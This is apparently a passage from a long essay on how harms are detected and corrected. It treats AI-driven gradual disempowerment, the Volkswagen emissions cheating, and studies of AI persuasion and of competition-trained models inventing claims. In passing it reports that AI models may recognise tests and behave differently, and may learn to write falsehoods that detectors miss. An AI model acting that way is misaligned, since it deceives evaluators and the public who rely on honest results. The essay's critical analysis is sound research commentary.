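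Evidence from Brazil supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) covers 3,167 municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Deaths of children under five fell more where voters elected a woman as mayor, or where women's share of seats in state and federal legislatures reached 20 percent. But places that start electing women may also be changing in other ways.

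In all these cases, the children whose lives were at stake had no vote. They depended on adults who lived with them and badly wanted them to survive.

### Farmed animals

Farmed animals also depend on human advocates, and have far fewer of them. The world's farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Breeders have selected chickens for fast growth and high meat yield per unit of feed. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised birds from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain averaged 905 grams and the newer one 4,202 grams. Birds that grow this fast are prone to lameness and heart failure. Weight gain is the proxy objective, and the bird's welfare is an omitted attribute that affects the price only when it affects the meat.

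Leverage requires both being needed and being able to refuse. The poultry industry could not exist without chickens, but chickens have no leverage because they can't agree to withhold anything.

Human advocates have won some corrections for farm animals. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* described Britain's intensive farms in 1964. The European Union agreed in 1999 to ban the barest kind of battery cage, and the ban took effect in 2012, 48 years after the book. Farmers could still keep hens in larger cages with perches and nests. About 1.4 million Europeans then signed a petition to end caged farming altogether. The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a law by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. The hens could not object, and most of the signers would vote on other issues.

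The contrast between farmed animals and people is imperfect, because animals lack political voice, economic leverage and language, and most consumers gain from cheap meat. People who lost only their leverage could still describe what was happening to them and vote against it. But farmed animals do show that correction comes slowly when it depends on the goodwill of others, and that those in charge lose little by postponing it.

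### Gradual disempowerment, claim by claim

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could slowly deprive people of both voice and leverage. No AI system would have to seize power or even disobey its owner. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
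2. People keep them in line in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behavior, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The three systems affect one another, so that trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely.
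6. If all three drift away from human interests, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

The explicit and implicit influences in the second claim don't correspond exactly to voice and leverage. A strike is an explicit act, but it succeeds only because the employer needs the strikers. This overlap makes the third claim plausible, because people whose work is no longer needed can still go on strike without anyone having to respond.

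The table sets out the main forms of leverage and what might replace them.

| What people can withhold | Why firms or states need it now | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Labor has earned about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century | AI systems and robots |
| Purchases | Consumers account for about 70 percent of US GDP | Spending by firms, states and AI systems, e.g. on computing and energy |
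| Taxes | Most governments rely heavily on their citizens' taxes | Taxes on the profits of AI |
| Military and police service | Governments need people who will carry out orders | Automated surveillance and weapons |

The last row matters even in dictatorships. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces sent to stop them did not fire. A government with automated forces would not need to worry whether its soldiers would obey. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a government might predict and prevent unrest, making protest much less effective.

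They argue that competition would lead firms and states to let this happen. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

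The argument about culture is less developed. In the past, ideas needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on much of the culture, especially if they were also good at persuading people. Their early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News reports and online posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and users could then get similar behavior from other companies' systems with a few lines of text. This shows that a pattern of behavior can spread between AI systems through published text, but it falls far short of showing that people are losing control of their culture.

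The fifth claim answers the objection that governments would step in if the economy stopped serving people. Those with economic power can also use it to influence governments, as the tobacco industry did for several decades. Intervention can also shift leverage from citizens to the state. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer depends on citizens' taxes, and citizens now depend on its payments.

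Kulveit and colleagues describe these mechanisms without estimating how likely they are or how long they would take. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment requires much weaker assumptions than absolute disempowerment, which could end in extinction but requires almost every step to progress far without anyone stopping it.

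Some critics reject the first claim because they doubt that institutions serve most people even now. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on US policy after accounting for the wishes of economic elites and interest groups. Other researchers dispute how much this matters, since middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions. If Gilens and Page are right, democratic institutions are poorly equipped to resist further losses. But economic leverage would also have given ordinary Americans less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, since the economy needed their work throughout the period studied.

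### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable resources to be badly governed. A government funded by oil has little need for educated, productive taxpayers and may neglect them. Drago and Laine expect powerful AI to have this effect on both governments and companies, since neither would need to invest in people whose work it could do without. They think firms will first stop hiring junior staff and then automate increasingly senior jobs.

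The loss of tax revenue can be put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a proposal to tax the use of AI models, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when labor's share is 60 percent, 26 percent when labor's share is 30 percent, and under 10 percent when labor's share is 10 percent. At that point no government could pay for a modern welfare state by taxing wages. It could tax consumption, but if most households lived on public payments, it would be taking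 back money it had paid out.

Irwin and colleagues doubt that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes would choose to look after them. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend mainly on oil, and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty" because such states have no incentive to care for them.

This is close to the truth for Venezuela, at least in recent years. According to ENCOVI, a household survey run by Venezuelan universities, about three quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021. But it is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The United Nations Development Programme ranked Oman first and Saudi Arabia fifth among 135 countries for progress in health, education and income between 1970 and 2010, relative to where each had started. Life expectancy in Oman rose by more than 25 years over that period. Both countries are now in the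 programme's highest category of human development. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty found poverty in Saudi Arabia on a visit in 2017, and many migrant workers in the Gulf live badly. But most Saudi and Omani citizens are not destitute, even though their governments have not taxed their wages.

Gulf rulers provide for their subjects partly because they fear revolt. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, and Sultan Qaboos of Oman promised 50,000 jobs. Their subjects paid little tax but could still make their countries hard to govern, and the rulers still needed human soldiers and police. The Gulf states show that a government may provide for people whose taxes it doesn't need, but not what it would do if it also had nothing to fear from them.

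They also show that welfare is different from political voice. Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on women driving in June 2018, weeks after arresting several of the women who had campaigned against it. In 2020, after oil prices fell, the government tripled the value-added tax to 15 percent and ended a cost-of-living allowance, and citizens had no election in which to respond. Good public services improve people's lives, but people without a political voice can't stop the government from withdrawing them.

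Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf and have little leverage, because employers can replace them and the state can deport them. So workers can lose leverage well before anyone stops needing the work, simply because each of them is easy to replace.

Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has oil, generous public services and free elections. But its government still depends on taxing its citizens. Taxes come to more than 40 percent of GDP, and the oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Norway had also been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, so voters could decide how to use the money.

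Alaska is a closer test of whether people keep their political voice when the state barely taxes them. Oil paid for most of the state's budget for decades, the state abolished its income tax in 1980, and nearly every resident receives a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half, and a lawsuit against the cut failed. In 2018 voters elected a candidate who promised to restore it, but the legislature did not agree. Alaskans kept and used their vote while paying the state almost nothing in taxes. But they also live under a federal constitution that the state can't change, and the state's economy still depends on them.

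Larger comparisons have not settled the matter. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth hinders democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues that foreign companies had kept. This record gives reason to worry about countries where rulers already escape accountability, and about AI wealth that arrives before voters control it. It gives much less support to the prediction that an established democracy would stop responding to its citizens because its source of revenue had changed.

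### Power without work

Retired people are a problem for the whole argument. Most don't work, and many live on public pensions, yet politicians are famously afraid of them. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, and charged better-off retirees a surtax to pay for it. The following summer, angry retirees in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful congressman. Congress repealed the law about 17 months after President Reagan signed it, which was a faster correction than London's, even though the retirees had no work to withhold.

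One reply is that retirees live among workers. Their children staff the government and pay its taxes, and most workers expect to retire one day and want the system to last. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no such group to protect everyone else. This difference matters, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Retirees kept the vote when they stopped working, and no politician found a way to take it from them. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, perhaps for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues need a reason to think that somebody would dismantle or bypass elections, and the main one they offer is competition between states.

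Citizens might also own part of the AI industry. Norway's fund is worth more than $300,000 per resident, and people who own shares in AI companies would gain from automation even if they lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't preserve power in periods of rapid growth. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost influence to entrepreneurs. Many landowning families remained rich for generations, though, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. A more immediate problem is that few people own many shares. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that households own. Spreading ownership more widely and then protecting it would take legislation, so citizens would still need a political voice.

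The disempowerment argument also depends on conditions that may not hold. AI would have to replace people in nearly all work, including new kinds of work that appear only after the first jobs are lost. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Some customers may always prefer a human nurse or teacher. Voters would also have to let this happen while their votes still counted.

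Voters may not see in time that they need to act. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain, and then collapse before automation is complete. As with the factory town, where welfare rose before it fell, the early results would be reassuring, so workers would have the least reason to use their leverage while it was greatest.

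### The labor market in 2026

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but it did not find losses across the workforce. Irwin and colleagues say an earlier version of this research showed a 16 percent rise in unemployment, but the study uses payroll records, which count people in jobs. Someone missing from a payroll may be unemployed, studying or working elsewhere.

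The pattern fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms would cut junior hiring first, but it would also fit a temporary adjustment in which young people move into other occupations. Either way, it is very far from the economy-wide loss of worker leverage in the disempowerment argument, which would require labor's share of income to fall from around 60 percent toward zero. These figures concern one age group in a limited set of occupations.

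Serious harm could still come long before that. Irwin and colleagues point to "Engel's Pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per worker rose quickly and wages stagnated. Hand-loom weavers suffered badly as power looms took over their trade. They asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, and Parliament refused. Few of them could vote, and every new loom made a strike less threatening. Most working men in British towns did not get the vote until 1867, by which time the trade had nearly vanished. The weavers lacked political voice while they were losing economic leverage, whereas workers in today's democracies would at least start with the vote.

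Some workers have used their leverage against AI while they have it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. The studios gave way partly because no software could yet do the writers' job well enough. A later strike might go differently. If union members believe that software could keep production going without them, they will settle for less or not strike at all. Employment statistics would not show this loss of leverage if the studios had not dismissed any writers.

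## Measurement and public knowledge: how harm is noticed and traced

People can vote or strike against a harm only if they know about it. Somebody has to detect the harm, by noticing that things are worse than normal, and somebody has to attribute it, by showing what caused it. In London, the harm showed in the death registers within weeks, but researchers were still arguing about influenza's share of the deaths half a century later.

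Either step, noticing harm or tracing it, can fail while the other succeeds. Doctors may see many sick children without knowing that a well is the cause. Chemists may know that a factory releases a poison although nobody has counted the people it makes ill. In both cases, the people harmed have nothing specific to ask a government or a court to stop.

### How a measured harm becomes a target

Suppose the factory town puts a pollution sensor in its river and fines the factories when the reading is too high. To lower the reading by one unit, the factories can clean their waste at a cost of 10, or move the waste pipe downstream of the sensor at a cost of 1. An optimizer that tries many changes and keeps the profitable ones will move the pipe, even if nobody tells it to deceive anyone and it has no concept of deception. The readings improve while the river below the sensor gets dirtier. This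 is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

The town's overseer now sees only a sensor reading that the optimizer has a reason to change, unlike the overseer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An overseer who trusts the sensor may know less about the river than one who has no sensor and walks along the bank.

An optimizer can also make harm harder to trace without anyone intending it. Researchers usually test whether something causes harm by comparing people exposed to it with similar people who aren't. If a recommendation system serves almost everyone and changes every day, few unexposed people remain and researchers have nothing fixed to study. The company could switch the system off for a random group of users and compare the results, but it would own the data and could withhold unfavorable findings.

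### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately created a gap between a test and reality. The case is still useful because regulators would have faced much the same problem if the gap had been accidental.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces Volkswagen's emissions cheating to 2006, when the company began designing a diesel engine for the American market. The United States was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. Engineers decided they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to recognize the official test, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it kept the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted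 up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired CAFEE, an engine research center at West Virginia University, to test diesel cars on American roads. CAFEE (2019) recalls that the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. The researchers exposed the gap without looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the contract at about $69,000.

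In the spring of 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along highways and over hills. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly roads. The report didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the engines in the first two cars as Volkswagen's.

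The same two high-emitting cars passed easily when tested on the rollers of a state laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer against a limit of about 0.043. The road tests all began with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones, so the road results should if anything have been better than the laboratory results. The gap also depended on where the researchers drove. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, one of the cars averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed, so a short test on such a stretch would have missed the excess emissions.

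### From a gap to a cause

The team had detected a problem but could not say what caused it. Emissions normally differ somewhat between the laboratory and the road. Dan Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by a gap of three to four times. The Stockholm Environment Institute lists ordinary reasons why diesel vehicles emit more on the road, such as engine tuning by manufacturers, faulty equipment and poor maintenance. A manufacturer that tunes its engines to pass the test can therefore produce a gap without cheating software.

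Volkswagen used this uncertainty. California's regulators and the EPA questioned the company and tested the cars themselves. By the Justice Department's account, employees spent about 18 months supplying data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In 2014, engineers made the software better at recognizing a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. The company told regulators that this update would reduce emissions problems.

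Volkswagen's engineers admitted the purpose of the software in the company's diesel cars to California's regulators on September 3, 2015. The regulators had made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. They could not determine the software's purpose from the exhaust, but they got the answer because they could keep new cars off the market.

The first of these cars went on sale in 2008, so it took about five years for anyone to measure the gap and another two to establish the cause. The victims could not have raised the alarm themselves. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, estimated that the excess emissions from cars sold between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. Spread across the country, so few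 deaths would never show up in the death registers as those from the London fog did. Researchers could estimate them only because they already knew how much the cars emitted.

The correction depended on a measurement that the company didn't control. Regulators had tested these models for years, but the company knew the procedure in advance. CAFEE could choose its own routes, which the software didn't recognize, because the cars were on sale to the public. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software. Volkswagen later had to agree to test its own vehicles with the same type of portable equipment. ICCT reports that Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States all now test emissions on the road. But it estimated in 2025 that 16 million older diesel vehicles with suspicious emissions, from many manufacturers, were still in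 use in Europe.

AI models raise a similar difficulty because they sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently than they do in ordinary use. This can happen without the developer planning it, since a model can learn to recognize tests during training. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, though a bad result is still informative. Outsiders also know little about how developers use AI inside their own companies, because most published figures come from the developers themselves.

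### Moloch's Bargain

Volkswagen's engineers chose to deceive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition alone would make AI systems less honest.

They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic goods from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two competing versions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 different people, who explained what they thought of each version and chose one.

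El and Zou used the choices in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", they trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In "text feedback", they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items for each task. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material and flagged harmful or false content.

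The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of its contests against the original, where 50 percent would be a tie.

| Task and content flagged | Qwen: gain in wins | Qwen: share flagged, before and after | Llama: gain in wins | Llama: share flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
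| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe behavior | 7.5 points | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Flagged content rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. It also rose in nine of ten cases under rejection fine-tuning. The exception both times was Llama on social media, which won more contests while spreading less disinformation.

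Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The proxy objectives were sales, votes and attention, and they omitted accuracy. The audience could not penalize an invented detail it had no way to check.

The percentage increases that El and Zou emphasize sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. Their largest figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 percent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. Dishonesty also did not closely track success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most under rejection fine-tuning, by 57 percent, but its sales hardly improved. The populism result depends on a political judgment, since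 El and Zou count populist language as a fault while accepting that it can express what voters really feel.

### What simulated audiences can show

Researchers can use a simulated audience to cheaply run thousands of contests in which only the training differs. These contests can show that a certain kind of pressure is enough to produce a certain kind of behavior, but not how often this happens in real markets, where customers return faulty goods, competitors expose false claims and regulators impose fines.

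The results also depend on how the researchers build the audience. When El and Zou replaced the 20 biographies with simple demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and place), the trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation and populism rose by an average of 18 and 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. An audience of AI models may also be biased toward text that resembles their own, so some of the gains may not come from better persuasion.

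One check with real people supports the sales result. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and original versions of Llama and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), very close to its score with the simulated audience. But participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. They never received a product, so they could not find out that a description was wrong. El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media, and they acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts, which could make training on human feedback less harmful.

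El and Zou point out that simulated buyers may become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them. The AI seller would then be trying to persuade another AI, and a human might not see a false claim until the parcel arrived.

### AI against expert persuaders

Tests with small models or artificial audiences provide little evidence of how well the strongest systems persuade real people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, and several of its researchers contributed to it.

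In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or a leading commercial AI model, assigned at random, and participants were not told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

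To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat.

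| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI, studied how their earlier conversations had gone, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

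The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier trials that also found factual content to be the main source of AI's persuasiveness. Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

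The total number of these claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A company accused of causing harm could use such a system to produce many plausible alternative explanations, which could make the harm harder to attribute. Volkswagen's explanations delayed regulators who had laboratories and engineers, which most members of the public lack.

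In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

### From a conversation to public opinion

These trials measured the effect of one conversation on people who had agreed to take part and were paid. Shaping public opinion is much harder, because most people ignore political messages and hear from many sides.

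The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers again asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effects, but the experiments didn't test this. Friends and doctors may also persuade better than the strangers in the study, because people already trust them.

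If competing parties use equally good systems to reach the same voters, their efforts may also largely cancel out, as much political advertising probably does. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test two persuaders competing for the same listener, so their results can't show how far this would happen. They point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. They also warn that when both sides depend on the same few AI companies, influence may pass to those companies, which can decide what their models will argue for.

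Opposing persuasion campaigns offset each other best when both sides are organized. In a disputed pollution case, a company with much to lose may face thousands of people who have each lost a little and don't yet know it, so only the company has an obvious reason to pay for persuasion. Even when two campaigns balance, a voter who has heard many claims from each is not necessarily closer to knowing what caused the harm. Balanced campaigns can leave votes unchanged and still make the harm more difficult to correct, because uncertainty about its cause is often enough to postpone action.

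### Sources that developers do not control

People who expect harm from AI to come to light can point to several sources of information that developers don't control. All of them existed in some form by December 2026, but some were more independent than others.

Independent evaluators are the closest equivalent to CAFEE. METR and the UK AI Security Institute were already testing advanced models, and academics could test any model sold to the public, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with systems from four companies. But the most capable models often spend months inside a company before release, and some never go on sale. To test an unreleased model, an outside evaluator usually needs the developer's permission, and the developer can influence what the evaluator sees. For example, OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood examined after the attack on Hugging Face. CAFEE would have learned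 much less if Volkswagen had chosen the cars and routes for its tests.

Evaluators could make their tests harder to recognize by using realistic tasks and changing them often. They could also monitor models in ordinary use, as inspectors now test cars on the road. Such monitoring takes more than money, because an AI system may do harm that nobody has thought of measuring, while inspectors testing exhaust know which gas to look for and have an instrument that can measure it.

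Incident reporting helps when a harm has already occurred. The public AI Incident Database has recorded cases since 2020, mostly from news reports, so it tends to miss harm that no journalist has noticed. Some developers also had a legal duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, though European officials still learned of some cases from the press. Incident reports are also a poor way to find harm that consists of small changes in millions of lives. Finding such harm requires general statistics, such as those from death registers and payroll records, that a society collects whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

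Whistleblowers can reveal what no outside test would find. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had required departing staff to promise never to criticize it or risk losing shares they had earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. By December 2026, California law protected some AI employees who reported serious dangers, and the EU's AI Office had a channel for anonymous reports. Volkswagen's history is a reason not to rely too much on whistleblowers. By the U.S. Department of Justice's account, engineers told two managers in 2012 about the software that cheated emissions tests, and both encouraged them to keep hiding it. Years passed before anyone told the regulators. If AI systems take over more of a company's work, fewer employees will be in a position to notice wrongdoing.

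AI can itself help detect harm. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out the factual claims in the conversations they studied and check them against the web, which would have taken human fact-checkers a very long time. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's flags with human judgments on 100 examples and found that they mostly agreed, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that people judged to encourage unsafe behavior.

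El and Zou suggest using such detectors during training to suppress bad behavior, but warn that no set of them will catch every kind. Another risk, as with the sensor in the river, is that a model that loses reward whenever a detector flags its output may learn to write falsehoods the detector misses instead of becoming more honest. To tell which has happened, an evaluator needs a second detector that was not used in training.

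## Whether AI could make correction faster and cheaper

In the factory town, the fastest optimizer could ruin the river in a month and clean it in about 20 days. AI might likewise speed up both harm and repair. Much of the delay in past corrections came from slow human work, such as counting deaths, finding the people affected, drafting rules and arguing about money. If AI can do this work in minutes, it makes little sense to compare fast AI with regulators working at the pace of the 1950s. This argument is probably the strongest reply to the pessimists, and its most developed version is about bargaining.

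### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle an externality among themselves, without a tax or a ban, if the law defines their rights clearly and bargaining costs are low.

Suppose a dye works pollutes a river and costs a fishery downstream £100 a week. A filter would stop the pollution for £60 a week. If the fishery has a right to clean water, the dye works would have to pay the fishery at least £100 a week for permission to pollute, so it buys the filter instead. If the dye works has a right to pollute, the fishery can offer it £80 a week to install the filter, which leaves each of them £20 a week better off. The river ends up clean in both cases, and the law determines only who pays. If the filter cost £150 a week, the river would stay dirty in both cases, because cleaning it would cost more than the damage.

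This result depends on low transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties to a deal, bargaining with them and holding them to it. If lawyers and water tests cost £50 a week, they cost more than the £40 the two sides would gain from a deal. The two sides would then make no deal, and the river would stay dirty unless the fishery already had a right to clean water. When bargaining is expensive, the starting rights therefore affect whether the river is clean as well as who pays.

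If the fishery were replaced by 10,000 households that each lose £1 a week, and the filter cost £6,000, the households would together gain £4,000 from a deal. But if it cost £2 to include each household, arranging the deal would cost £20,000. Each household would also have a reason to let the others pay, because it would get the clean water anyway. If the households held the right, the dye works would need permission from all 10,000, and any of them could hold out for more money.

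*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who normally favors free markets, uses the example of a bakery to argue that bargaining breaks down in large groups. A few neighbors who dislike the bakery's noise might settle for free bread, but a whole city that breathes its smoke can't negotiate with it. Coase himself accepted this limit. Londoners could not have bargained their smoke away either, and dealing with it took an Act of Parliament.

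### AI agents as negotiators

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) examines AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. Learning prices, writing contracts and checking that others keep them are expensive mainly because they take human time, and software could do them very cheaply. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental while handling many other negotiations.

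Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) applies this idea to externalities. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a family whose child has asthma. Their agent announces a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and takes the cheaper one. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. If this worked, people could get a response to a harm in seconds instead of waiting years for an inquiry and a law.

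Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd prices. He suggests that when a developer wants to build in a neighborhood, each homeowner could privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one offer. He thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating, because everyone would receive the same price. But if the price has to satisfy every homeowner, the homeowner who asks for the most sets it and can raise it by exaggerating.

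This problem remains even if negotiation takes no time or money. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when only you know how much a shared benefit is worth to you, and nobody can force you to take part, the chance that a group agrees to a worthwhile deal can shrink toward zero as the group grows. Loyal AI agents would not remove this obstacle, since they would misstate the benefit's value whenever that helped their owners.

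Krier also proposes regularly taxing people on the price they claim, so somebody who values their home at $10 million to block a project would pay tax on $10 million. This could discourage exaggeration, but some authority would have to impose the tax. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes another scheme for cases where people are uncertain and disagree about the harm. Its payments depend partly on results that everyone can observe, so nobody has to reveal private information. This scheme is also a form of regulation, but it demands less of officials than a tax that requires them to know the exact cost of the harm.

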